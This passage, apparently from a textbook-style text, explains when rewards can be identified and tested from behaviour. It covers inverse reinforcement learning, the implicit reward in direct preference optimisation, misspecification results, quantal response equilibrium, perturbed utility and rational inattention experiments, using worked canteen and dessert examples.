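Suppose cake leaves the employee tired the next day and fruit leaves her alert. She takes cake on 50% of her alert days and 60% of her tired days. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, all three reward functions in this table fit her behaviour exactly. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the predicted behaviour, so the reward for fruit on an alert day is set to 0.

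| V(alert) − V(tired) | Fruit, alert | Cake, alert | Fruit, tired | Cake, tired | Cake predicted under the new recipe (alert, tired) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 50%, 60% |
| 1.54 | 0 | 1.39 | −1.76 | 0.03 | 80%, 86% |
| −1.54 | 0 | −1.39 | 1.32 | 0.34 | 20%, 27% |

In the middle row she likes cake but wants to be alert tomorrow. In the bottom row she dislikes cake but eats it because she wants to be tired.

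The last column shows what each reward function predicts if the baker changes the recipe so that cake no longer affects her, and she is tired on half of all days whatever she eats. Her dessert then has no influence on the next day, so only the immediate rewards matter, and the three predictions differ widely.

If the analyst observes her in both environments, the same reward function has to fit both policies:

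λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

There is one such equation for every state and action, nk in all, but only 2n unknowns, the values of V₁ and V₂. With three or more actions, the equations outnumber the unknowns and may have no solution. In that case no reward function explains both policies, and the model is wrong. The model is testable even with two actions, because adding suitable constants to V₁ and V₂ changes none of the equations. The unknowns therefore provide at most 2n − 1 degrees of freedom, which leaves at least nk − 2n + 1 restrictions.

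The dessert example has one restriction. Cake makes tomorrow worse by the same amount whether she is alert or tired today, so removing that effect must multiply her odds of taking cake by the same factor in both states. If she now takes cake on 80% of alert days, her odds on those days have risen from 1 to 4, so her odds on tired days must rise from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 86%. If she takes cake on only 70% of tired days, no reward function fits. A third dessert would raise the number of restrictions to three.

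If she does take it on 86% of tired days, her rewards are those in the middle row, up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that when two environments differ enough in how actions lead to states, either no reward function fits the behavior in both or only one does, up to a constant. Observing an agent with the same rewards under two discount factors can also determine the rewards up to a constant. It would in the dessert example, because the discount factor changes how much tomorrow's tiredness weighs against today's cake.

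A failed prediction still has several possible explanations. The new recipe may have changed the taste, or her choices may have become more or less random, which would mean a different λ. Cake followed by an alert morning and fruit followed by a tired morning also never occurred under the old recipe. If the reward can depend on how she feels the next day as well as on today's state and dessert, the analyst can give these outcomes any rewards that make the new policy fit. Every pair of policies then has a common reward function again.

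### Assumptions that make one environment enough

An analyst can restrict the reward function instead of changing the environment. The table shows several restrictions applied to the dessert example. The count of free reward numbers excludes the constant that never affects choices.

| Assumption or data | Choice probabilities | Free reward numbers | Falsifiable | Rewards identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
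| One environment, rewards unrestricted | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| Fruit is worth 0 in both states | 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| Reward depends only on being alert or tired | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Last two days before she leaves the company | 3 | 3 | no | yes |
| Last three days before she leaves | 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Two environments (old and new recipe) | 4 | 3 | yes | yes |

Economists often choose the assumption in the second row. In their field of *dynamic discrete choice*, which Rawat and Rust survey alongside inverse reinforcement learning, models assume that a person always takes the best option. Her behaviour looks noisy because each option's reward includes a passing mood that the analyst can't see. If the moods follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices obey the same formula as those of an agent that values entropy, so observing them can't show whether she likes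 variety or has moods.

To recover rewards, economists commonly assume that they know the reward of one *anchor* action in every state. This supplies exactly the n missing numbers, so the model still fits any behaviour. With fruit anchored at 0, it predicts that the employee will take cake on 45% of alert days and 55% of tired days under the new recipe. If her true rewards are those in the middle row of the earlier table, the correct figures are 80% and 86%. The analyst could not detect this error from her behaviour under the old recipe. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

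Economists accept such risks because they want to predict the effects of government policies that their data don't cover. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little over time to show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Such conclusions rest partly on restrictions that the original data couldn't test. The risk depends on the question, because some predictions about new government policies are the same under every reward function that fits the data. Some restrictions can also be tested. If an economist writes the reward as a formula with fewer free parameters than there are free choice probabilities,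 some patterns of choice will fit no version of the formula.

If the reward depends only on the state, the person can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads. Cao and colleagues give an exact test for this case, a system of nk equations in n unknowns that has a solution only if some state-only reward explains the policy. The employee fails the test. Cake leads to a tired day and fruit to an alert one from either state, so she should take cake equally often in both states, but she takes it on 50% of alert days and 60% of tired ones.

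A known end date helps because it changes how much future is left. On the employee's last day at the company, she has no future there to consider, so her choice reflects only her taste. The day before, her choice also reflects its effect on the last day. If she starts alert on the second-to-last day, these two days give three probabilities, just enough to determine her rewards, and a third day adds two restrictions. This assumes that her rewards stay the same from day to day. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the rewards of entropy-maximising agents when each action's outcome is certain, along with efficient algorithms for checking whether an environment meets those conditions. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to uncertain outcomes.

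### Direct preference optimisation

Developers of language models use a close relative of the entropy rule. They train a model to earn reward for its answers, minus β times the divergence of its answer probabilities from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref), where π is the trained model's probability for an answer and π_ref is the reference model's. Each prompt x calls for one answer y and leads to no later state, so the future drops out of the identity:

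r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

Here c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. If the reference model gives all answers equal probability, this reward is the log-policy reward again. Any language model that gives nonzero probability to exactly the same answers as the reference model therefore maximises some reward function under this penalty, however its developers trained it.

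*Direct preference optimisation* substitutes the right-hand side of the identity for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. c(x) cancels because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. The developer can then fit the language model directly to people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model.

The formula gives a reward for every policy, so the existence of this reward is no evidence that the language model wants anything. The reward also depends on the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the trained model gives an answer a probability of 20%. If the reference model gave it 10%, the answer's reward is 0.07 higher than that of an answer whose probability did not change. If the reference model gave it 40%, the reward is 0.07 lower.

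The analyst can test the account by keeping the reward fixed and varying the penalty weight β, which serves the same purpose as adding a second environment. If training reaches the optimum, doubling β should halve the logarithm of the change in the odds between two answers relative to the reference model, so a fourfold rise in the odds should become a twofold rise. This test requires knowing the form of the penalty. The human comparisons offer a separate test, because the Bradley-Terry formula still requires that, for any three answers A, B and C to the same prompt, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C.

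### When the decision rule is slightly wrong

No simple rule describes people exactly, so it matters how far a small error in the rule can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for three rules: optimal choice, the entropy rule, and *Boltzmann rationality*, which applies the logistic formula to the value of taking each action and then behaving optimally. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way, whatever their units, and at distance 1 if they rank them in reverse order.

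If the decision rule is correct and the environment stays the same, ambiguity does little harm under the two noisy rules, because all the reward functions that fit a policy rank policies identically, as the three rows of the dessert table do under the old recipe. This guarantee fails when the environment changes. If where actions lead changes at all, there are two reward functions that fit the same behaviour but are at distance 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next.

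Of the three rules, optimal choice leaves the analyst no room for error about how the person chooses. Under either noisy rule, an analyst who wants the full ranking of policies can be wrong only about the amount of noise. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality and needs only the best policy can still find it if the person follows any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability.

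The most worrying result is Skalse and Abate's proof that even a tiny error in the discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. In the dessert example, this could happen if the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and infers a reward function that includes a bonus of 910 for eating cake and a penalty of 1,000 for starting a day tired. At 0.91 the two cancel, so they don't affect the fit. If the employee's discount factor is really 0.9, a bonus of 10 for cake is left over, more than five times the largest gap between cake and fruit in the table. A method that preferred small rewards would avoid this particular problem. Small errors about where actions lead can distort the inferred reward in a similar way.

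Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous decision rule is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the policy, which includes both noisy rules. Someone whose reward for cake is 0.01 higher than for fruit takes cake 50.25% of the time. If her reward for fruit were 0.01 higher instead, she would take cake 49.75% of the time. The two policies are almost identical, but the reward functions are at distance 1 because the scale ignores the size of the rewards. An observer would need to see about 160,000 choices for 50.25% to be two standard errors above one half.

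Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, and they suggest requiring a minimum size. Getting such a weak preference backwards also does the person very little harm, though it is a complete failure by their measure. The theorem is a good reason not to draw conclusions from nearly even choices, but a much weaker reason to doubt an inference about someone who takes cake nine times out of ten.

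Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also have a negative result but reached a more hopeful conclusion. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, then for any set of recorded actions there is a demonstrator who differs from the assumed rule by an arbitrarily small amount in every state but whose reward function is far from the inferred one. To construct such a demonstrator, Hong and colleagues had to alter the probabilities of exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice.

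The positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c > 0 as the reward parameters vary. The expected squared error in those parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person's actual policy and the policy the model predicts from her true rewards.

For a single choice between curry and soup whose rewards differ by at most 3, the logistic rule has a c of about 0.045. Suppose that, given the employee's true rewards, the model predicts she will take curry 62% of the time, and she actually takes it 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.00084, so if her actual rule also meets the condition, the bound allows an error of about 0.19 in the reward difference. With plenty of data, the analyst's actual error would be 0.08.

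Hong and colleagues report that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in their experiments. They used grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and some human demonstrations. They also describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

These two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between parameters, so a preference of 0.01 for cake counts as nearly equal to a preference of 0.01 for fruit. Skalse and Abate object that rewards can be close by this measure and still lead to very different behaviour, and that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function. When the reward is unrestricted, changing V leaves every probability the same, so the curve is flat in those directions and no positive c exists. Hong and colleagues' bound therefore applies only after the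 analyst has restricted the reward enough to identify it, and it does not establish whether the restriction is true.

### Reward sets from several imperfect demonstrators

Another response to ambiguity is to keep every reward function that fits instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this with several imperfect demonstrators, without specifying how each one makes mistakes. The analyst only sets a limit on how much less reward each demonstrator's policy could earn than the best policy. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the analyst keeps those that satisfy every limit.

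Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions nobody else has tried and the declared loss is small enough. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations of state and action and the new one spends 10% of the time outside them, a declared loss below 0.005 suffices, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. With enough variety among the demonstrators, the set can approach the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if none of them is close to optimal. Standard methods that fit one reward function to all the data can keep a fixed error in cases where this method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

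These guarantees assume that the declared losses are not too small, which the analyst cannot fully check from the demonstrators' behaviour. A constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it stays in the set whatever losses are declared, and the set is never empty. Kim and colleagues treat such rewards as a practical nuisance because they can't separate good behaviour from bad, and add conditions to avoid them. Excluding them also makes the model falsifiable. If no other reward function remains, either the demonstrators do not share a reward function or at least one of them is worse than the analyst declared.

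## Free choice noise: quantal response equilibrium

The methods in the last section infer unknown rewards by assuming a particular kind of noise. In economics experiments, the experimenter usually sets the payoffs, so the analyst knows them and instead adjusts the noise to fit the choices. *Quantal response equilibrium* is the standard model of this kind for games, in which the value of an action depends on what other players do.

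### Noisy players in a game

Two players choose at the same time. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives their payoffs in cents, with Row's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 90, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Down | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. This game has only one, in which Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a tenth of the time, making both of Row's actions worth 9 cents and both of Column's worth 5. When McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber ran the game with students, Row players chose Up about 64% of the time and Column players chose Left about 23% of the time, both more often than in equilibrium. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reprints the results.

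In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proposed a model that allows for such departures. Each player adds a random error, zero on average, to the expected payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest total. Play is in equilibrium when each player responds this way to the other players' actual choice probabilities. In the experiment, Up earned Row about 21 cents on average and Down about 8, while Right earned Column 6.4 cents and Left 3.6. Both players therefore chose the better action more often, but not always.

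Most applications assume *logit* errors, which produce the logistic rule from the canteen example, with one adjustable number, λ, for how strongly choices respond to payoffs. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Some economists derive the same rule by assuming that people trade off payoffs against the effort of choosing precisely.

Economists had good reason to be impressed by the model, which accounted for behaviour in auctions, bargaining and coordination games that Nash equilibrium got wrong. In some versions of the traveller's dilemma, where two players each name a claim and the lower claimant gets a bonus, Nash equilibrium predicts the lowest claim, while the logit model predicts that nearly all claims will be near the highest. Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote in 2004 that quantal response equilibrium almost always explains the direction of departures from Nash, and should replace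 Nash as the benchmark for other models.

### Any pattern of play fits

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how strongly this good fit supports the model. Nash equilibrium is the case without noise, so adding noise can only improve the fit, though they agreed the improvement was often large. They proved that if the errors need only average zero and be independent across a player's actions, the model can reproduce any pattern of play in any finite game, as long as every action has some probability. The result also holds if the errors can be correlated but must all follow the same distribution. The usual assumption is that errors are independent and identically distributed, and dropping either requirement makes the model unfalsifiable in a single game, however often people play it.

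The construction works even for one person choosing between actions with known payoffs. Suppose action 1 pays 0 and action 2 pays 1, and the analyst wants the model to predict that she takes action 1 80% of the time. Let the error on action 1 be 1.5 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2, and let the error on action 2 be 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. Both errors average zero, for action 1 because 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.2 × 6.

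| Error on action 1 | Error on action 2 | Probability | Total for action 1 | Total for action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.25 | action 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | action 1 |
| −6 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −6 | 1.25 | action 2 |
| −6 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −6 | 0.75 | action 2 |

An error can average zero and still favour an action most of the time, provided that it occasionally counts heavily against that action. Haile and colleagues built their proof from two-valued errors of this kind, and showed in an earlier draft that smooth distributions can also match the probabilities exactly.

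If both errors must follow the same distribution, the analyst can correlate them. Let the error on action 2 be drawn uniformly between −5 and 5. The error on action 1 is that number plus 2 or, if the sum exceeds 5, that number minus 8. Both errors are then uniformly distributed between −5 and 5, but in 80% of draws the error on action 1 is larger by 2, so action 1 is chosen even though its payoff is lower by 1.

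With more than two actions, the analyst has to choose the sizes of the errors more carefully. To get probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the analyst makes the first action's error much larger in magnitude than the second's, and the second's much larger than the third's. If the first error is positive, which happens half the time, the agent takes action 1. Otherwise, the agent takes action 2 if the second error is positive, which has probability 0.6, so action 2 has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the agent takes action 3.

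In a game, the analyst calculates each action's expected payoff from the opponents' observed play and constructs errors for each player separately. Each player then responds to the others' observed play, so the equilibrium condition holds automatically.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allowed any decision rule, including one that ignores rewards. Here the model rules out nothing even though the player always maximises payoff plus error and the analyst knows the payoffs. Haile and colleagues add that if the payoffs were unknown, the analyst could learn nothing about them from play in a single game. They consider this unimportant for laboratory work, where the payoffs are known, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to infer rewards. If the analyst instead fixes the error distribution and leaves the payoffs free, the rewards can be identified but the model cannot be tested, as in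 the canteen with two dishes. Haile and colleagues note that Steven Berry proved in 1994 that for any given error distribution and any choice probabilities, some set of average utilities reproduces those probabilities.

As with the daily slice of cake, the right advice depends on how the analyst interprets the choices. If the errors are miscalculations, the person in the table would benefit from being stopped from taking action 1. But if they are parts of the payoff that the experimenter left out, she takes action 1 exactly when it is worth more to her.

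### What one game can refute

If a player's two errors are independent and identically distributed, their difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The player then takes the better action at least half the time, so choosing the worse action 80% of the time refutes the model.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an early draft of the theorem by Haile and colleagues. They accepted the result, gave simple one-person examples of their own, and argued that the model needs economically sensible restrictions. Their *regular* version places four conditions directly on how choice probabilities respond to payoffs:

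- Every action has some probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising one action's payoff, with the others unchanged, makes that action more likely.
- A better-paying action is more likely than a worse-paying one.

The last condition, *monotonicity*, rules out four fifths of the possible outcomes in the game above. Up is the better action for Row whenever Column plays Left more than 10% of the time, and Left is the better action for Column whenever Row plays Up less than half the time. Only outcomes with Up at 50% or more and Left between 10% and 50% are consistent with both, and the observed 64% and 23% are among them. In a similar game, Goeree and colleagues calculated that only 16.7% of outcomes fit. When they lowered Row's largest payoff from 9 to 0, the new permitted region shared only one point with the old one, where both players choose each action half the time.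 A player who ignored the change would therefore almost certainly refute the model, even if the analyst allowed different noise in each game.

In two-player games of this size, the logit formula adds no further restriction if each player has a separate λ, because the analyst can choose the two values to fit any point inside the permitted region. Fitting 64% and 23% requires Column's λ to be about ten times Row's. With one λ for both players, the permitted outcomes shrink to a curve. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that the single-λ version fitted badly, and proposed letting λ differ between players.

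Even with one shared λ, the model can fit a wide range of outcomes. In a game with three actions per player that McKelvey and Palfrey studied in 1995, one action is clearly bad, and the logit model predicts that players almost never take it. By varying λ, the analyst can produce nearly any split between the other two actions, as long as the better one is at least as common. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating the full range of outcomes that a version of the model permits in a particular game before drawing conclusions from its fit.

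Monotonicity is an assumption that could be wrong. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3 and independent, bell-shaped errors. The error variance is 10 for the option worth 1 and 0.01 for the other two. The person takes the worst option about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. Their working paper gives the share for the worst option as about half, which would need a much larger variance. They knew of no systematic evidence that people choose like this.

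Economists have also criticised the regular version for permitting too much. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, call the unrestricted model "completely vacuous" and say the regular one makes fairly weak predictions in many games. In a public-goods game, for example, it allows people with higher costs to contribute more often than people with lower costs. Friedman and Mauersberger add the conditions that all players respond to payoffs in the same way, that only differences in payoffs affect choices, and that relabelling the actions has no effect. In their examples, these conditions rule out more than half of the outcomes the regular version permits.

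### Holding the noise fixed across games

A second game can test the model if the analyst has to use the same errors in both games. Suppose the payoff gap between the two actions in the earlier table rises from 1 to 2. An error of 1.5 is now too small to close the gap, so the model predicts that she never takes action 1. Other errors might fit both observations, but no fixed distribution makes her take action 1 more often as the gap widens. If she took it 80% of the time at a gap of 1 and 85% at a gap of 2, every version with fixed errors would be wrong.

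As in the canteen, the logit model predicts that people who choose the better action 73% of the time at a gap of 1 will choose it 88% of the time at a gap of 2. If the analyst estimates λ again for the second game, the model can fit any figure above 50%.

Haile and colleagues say that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each treatment, but Goeree and colleagues say that most of the experimental papers cited against them kept the same errors throughout. Fixed noise has a mixed record. A single noise distribution explained how play changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma, but a formal test on auction data rejected fixed noise, and Camerer and colleagues found that it predicted poorly across different games. These failures may count only against fixed noise. Goeree and colleagues point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about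 hundreds of dollars.

Haile and colleagues proposed two tests that don't require a formula for the errors. One compares games with different payoffs, assuming that the error distribution stays the same. The analyst ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs changed between the games. If the payoffs of three actions changed by +3, +1 and −1, the first action must not become less common and the third must not become more common.

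The other test removes actions. Suppose a player takes action 3 90% of the time when action 1 is the only alternative, and 90% of the time when action 2 is. The errors then make action 1 better than action 3 at most 10% of the time, and the same is true of action 2. With all three available, she must take action 3 at least 80% of the time. Testing the full set and each of the three pairs gives nine such restrictions. The noise may vary with the payoffs here, as long as removing an action leaves the errors on the remaining ones unchanged. But the test works only if removing an action doesn't change how the other players respond. This condition holds, for instance, when the player moves first and her opponent sees what she did.

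### A failed prediction and its repair

Goeree and colleagues (2002) designed a game to separate noise from risk aversion. Column's safe action pays 160 or 200 cents and the risky one pays 10 or 370, depending on what Row does. Row has a similar choice. If players care only about average payoffs and their errors are symmetric, Column must take the risky action at least half the time. If Column took it less often, Row's risky action would pay more on average than Row's safe one, so Row would take it more than half the time. Column's risky action would then also pay more on average, which contradicts Column taking it less than half the time.

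In the experiment, 68 students played ten rounds each. Column players took the risky action 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. Given how the Row players behaved, the risky action was worth about 201 cents on average and the safe one 181.

Goeree and colleagues then replaced each payoff x with a utility of x^(1−r), where r measures risk aversion and r = 0 means the player cares only about the average payoff. The model fitted well with r = 0.44, but this fit is weak evidence on its own because the model had two free parameters, r and the amount of noise, to match two frequencies.

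The estimates from other data are better evidence. An earlier experiment by Ochs gave an r of 0.42. The four games run by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber gave 0.43, where one r and one noise parameter had to fit eight frequencies. The students in the new experiment also chose between lotteries with the same payoffs as the game, which gave an r of 0.31. The equilibrium calculated from the lottery choices alone was close to how people had played the game, though it could easily have been far off.

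Adding risk aversion has weaknesses too. The noise parameter was 0.010, 0.150 and 0.042 in the three sets of games, which the researchers attribute to differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures. Ochs had also paid people in lottery tickets, which was meant to remove risk aversion. Goeree and colleagues conclude that this failed, but r may instead reflect something else that makes people respond less to large payoffs. A model in which players misjudge probabilities fitted Ochs's data almost as well. It required people to underweight small probabilities, whereas researchers usually explain other experiments by assuming that people overweight them. The evidence from those experiments favours risk aversion far more clearly than the fit does.

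### Unknown payoffs and unknown noise

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) later turned comparisons across games into a formal test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*. The test leaves the error distribution free but takes the monetary payoffs as given. They rejected the model for pooled data from a series of matching-pennies games, but could not reject it for over half of the individual players. Pooling assumes that all players share one pattern of noise, so the pooled result may be weak evidence about any single player.

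In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) let each person's utility for money vary freely as well. They assumed that utility depends only on the person's own winnings and rises with them, and that both utility and the error distribution stay the same across games. They proved that with enough variation in the prizes, the data determine both the utility and the error distribution, and the model still imposes restrictions that can be tested. The model requires the same amount of money to have the same utility wherever it appears, whereas an unrestricted reward function would not.

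In their own matching-pennies experiment, they rejected the model for 70% of participants under the usual assumptions and for 30% with the flexible version. Some of that drop was inevitable, since a more flexible model is harder to reject, but the flexible version also predicted held-out choices better. In simulations where players followed the model, tests that assumed the wrong utility or error distribution could reject it more than 90% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. The flexible test avoided this, and still rejected almost all simulated data from players who reason only a fixed number of steps about their opponents.

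Hoelzemann and colleagues also found that participants' errors didn't average zero. Participants tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen. When two actions are nearly equal and the slightly worse one is on top, someone with this bias will choose it more often than the better one, which violates monotonicity.

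## Free penalty terms and indifference thresholds

In quantal response equilibrium, imperfect choices come from random errors. In another family of models, people choose as well as they can after subtracting a penalty, such as the effort of concentrating, from reward. A penalty based on entropy, with a known weight, produces the logistic rule. If the analyst can choose the penalty, the model's falsifiability depends mainly on whether the penalty must stay the same from one choice to the next.

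### One penalty for all options and menus

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, studied an agent who decides how likely to make each option. A *menu* A is the set of options on offer, and the agent picks probabilities p to maximise the sum, over all options z in the menu, of

u(z)p(z) − c(p(z))

Here u(z) is the reward for option z and c is the penalty. The analyst can choose any c that is *strictly convex*, meaning that each further increase in an option's probability adds more to the penalty than the last, and steep enough near zero that every option keeps some probability. This model is called *additive perturbed utility*.

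Suppose the canteen employee has found her best probabilities. Moving a little probability from soup to curry must then gain her nothing, so reward minus the slope of the penalty must be the same for every dish on the menu. This is the first-order condition:

u(x) + λ(A) = c′(P(x|A))

P(x|A) is the probability that she takes dish x from menu A, c′ is the slope of the penalty, and λ(A) is the same number for every dish on that menu. Because the penalty is strictly convex, its slope rises with probability. Of any two dishes on the menu, the one with the higher reward therefore has the higher probability, whatever else is on the menu.

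Suppose a diner chooses curry 60% of the time and soup 40%. When the canteen adds salad, she chooses curry 20% of the time, soup 50% and salad 30%. Her choices from the first menu imply that curry has the higher reward, but her choices from the second imply that soup does, so no strictly convex penalty fits both.

Leaving the penalty free makes some predictions less precise than the logistic rule's. If someone chooses curry over soup 73.1% of the time, and soup over salad equally often, the logistic rule requires them to choose curry over salad exactly 88.1% of the time. With a free penalty, any figure above 73.1% fits, though 60% still doesn't. The logistic rule also requires the ratio between two dishes' probabilities to be the same in every menu. If curry beats one mediocre dish by 62% to 38%, it should be chosen about 15% of the time against nine such dishes. Under a penalty of −log p,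 which the economist John Harsanyi used, it would be chosen 11% of the time, barely more than each of the others.

A consistent ordering is not enough to satisfy the model. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, applied here to the canteen, the choices look orderly:

| Menu | Curry | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 47.5% | 42.5% | 10% |
| Curry and soup | 52.5% | 47.5% | |
| Curry and salad | 57.5% | | 42.5% |
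| Soup and salad | | 52.5% | 47.5% |

Curry is always chosen more often than soup, soup is always chosen more often than salad, and adding a dish always lowers the shares of the others. But two probabilities repeat: 42.5% is the share for both soup on the full menu and salad against curry, and 47.5% is the share for both curry on the full menu and salad against soup. Equal probabilities mean equal slopes, so adding the two first-order equations shows that curry and soup should be chosen equally often against salad, whereas curry is chosen 57.5% of the time and soup 52.5%. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that the model fits if and only if the probabilities contain no contradiction of this kind, which an analyst can check in a finite number of steps.

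The choices also determine the rewards, up to their units and zero point, but only if there are unlimited options whose rewards cover every possible value. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that no real application can meet this requirement. With ten dishes, for example, the analyst learns the order of their rewards and how some of the gaps between those rewards compare.

### Penalties that vary

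The model cannot explain the reversal of curry and soup even if the penalty has a different weight in each menu. With a weight of w for the pair and v for the larger menu, the reward gap between curry and soup would have to equal both w[c′(0.6) − c′(0.4)], which is positive, and v[c′(0.2) − c′(0.5)], which is negative. Giving the penalty a different shape in each menu fails too, because its slope still rises with probability.

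The penalty could instead differ between dishes but stay the same across menus, perhaps because the employee finds it harder to resist curry than soup. When the menu changes, only λ changes in the first-order condition, so the probabilities of all the remaining dishes must move in the same direction. Adding salad lowered curry's probability from 60% to 20% but raised soup's from 40% to 50%, so this version fails as well.

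When the canteen offers only curry and soup, she chooses curry 60% of the time and soup 40%. The table shows three ways her choices might change when it adds salad, with percentages for curry, soup and salad in that order.

| What the penalty may vary with | Fits 65, 25, 10 | Fits 20, 30, 50 | Fits 20, 50, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | no |
| The menu | yes | no | no |
| The dish | no | yes | no |
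| Both | yes | yes | yes |

When the penalty can vary with both, the analyst can fit any choices with any rewards. One way is to set the penalty for dish z in menu A to

u(z)p + p log(p / P(z|A))

where P(z|A) is the probability the analyst observed. The first part cancels the reward. The second part, summed over the menu, is the divergence between her policy and her observed policy, which is smallest when the two are equal. The analyst has in effect used her own behaviour as the reference model that she is penalised for leaving. Each of these penalties is strictly convex, so convexity alone places no restriction on her behaviour.

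### Attention as a cost

In models of *rational inattention*, the cost is for gathering information. A person decides how carefully to look before choosing, and maximises expected reward minus the cost of looking. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, asked which mistakes fit such a model when the analyst can choose any cost. They proved that two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

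- *No improving action switches*: given what the person's choices imply she knew, no other action would have had a higher expected reward.
- *No improving attention cycles*: she could not have earned more in total by swapping the information she gathered between problems, for example by using her careful look at a cheap problem on an expensive one.

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested both conditions with students who looked at screens of 100 red and blue balls. In one experiment, either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal probability, and the student had to say which. There was no time limit, so students could count the balls. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added to the chance of winning $40. Paying in chances to win makes the reward proportional to the points for anyone who maximises expected utility, so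 the analyst doesn't have to estimate the reward.

Here the second condition requires that accuracy never falls as the reward rises. Let q₁ and K₁ be a student's accuracy and attention cost when 5 points are at stake, and q₂ and K₂ the same when 95 are. If she chose her level of attention well in both cases, then

5q₁ − K₁ ≥ 5q₂ − K₂ and 95q₂ − K₂ ≥ 95q₁ − K₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves 90(q₂ − q₁) ≥ 0. Lower accuracy at the higher reward would therefore rule out every cost function.

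Average accuracy rose from 67% when the reward was 5 points to 75% when it was 95. If we treat the group as one person, the inequalities also limit the penalty for the extra eight percentage points of accuracy to between 0.4 and 7.6 points. Including the two intermediate rewards narrows this range to roughly 2.5 to 5 points.

Of the 52 students, 81% showed no significant violation of either condition. This is weak evidence for the model because a student who guessed at random would have an accuracy near 50% at every reward and would usually pass too. Dean and Neligh call the setting undemanding. The rise in average accuracy is better evidence, since random guessing would not have produced it.

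Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments distinguished rational inattention from rival models. Students could take a certain 50 points or choose option b, which paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and clearly less if there were 49. Working out the number was hardly worth the effort. Dean and Neligh then added option c, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made it worth looking carefully, and a student who found 51 red balls should take b. When there were 51, the share choosing b rose from 28% to 56%. Adding an option can't make an existing one more popular in models where people's tastes vary randomly, where they perceive the balls with a fixed amount of noise, or where an additive penalty doesn't vary with the menu. Only 28 students took part, but the result went against several established models and in the direction that rational inattention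 had suggested beforehand.

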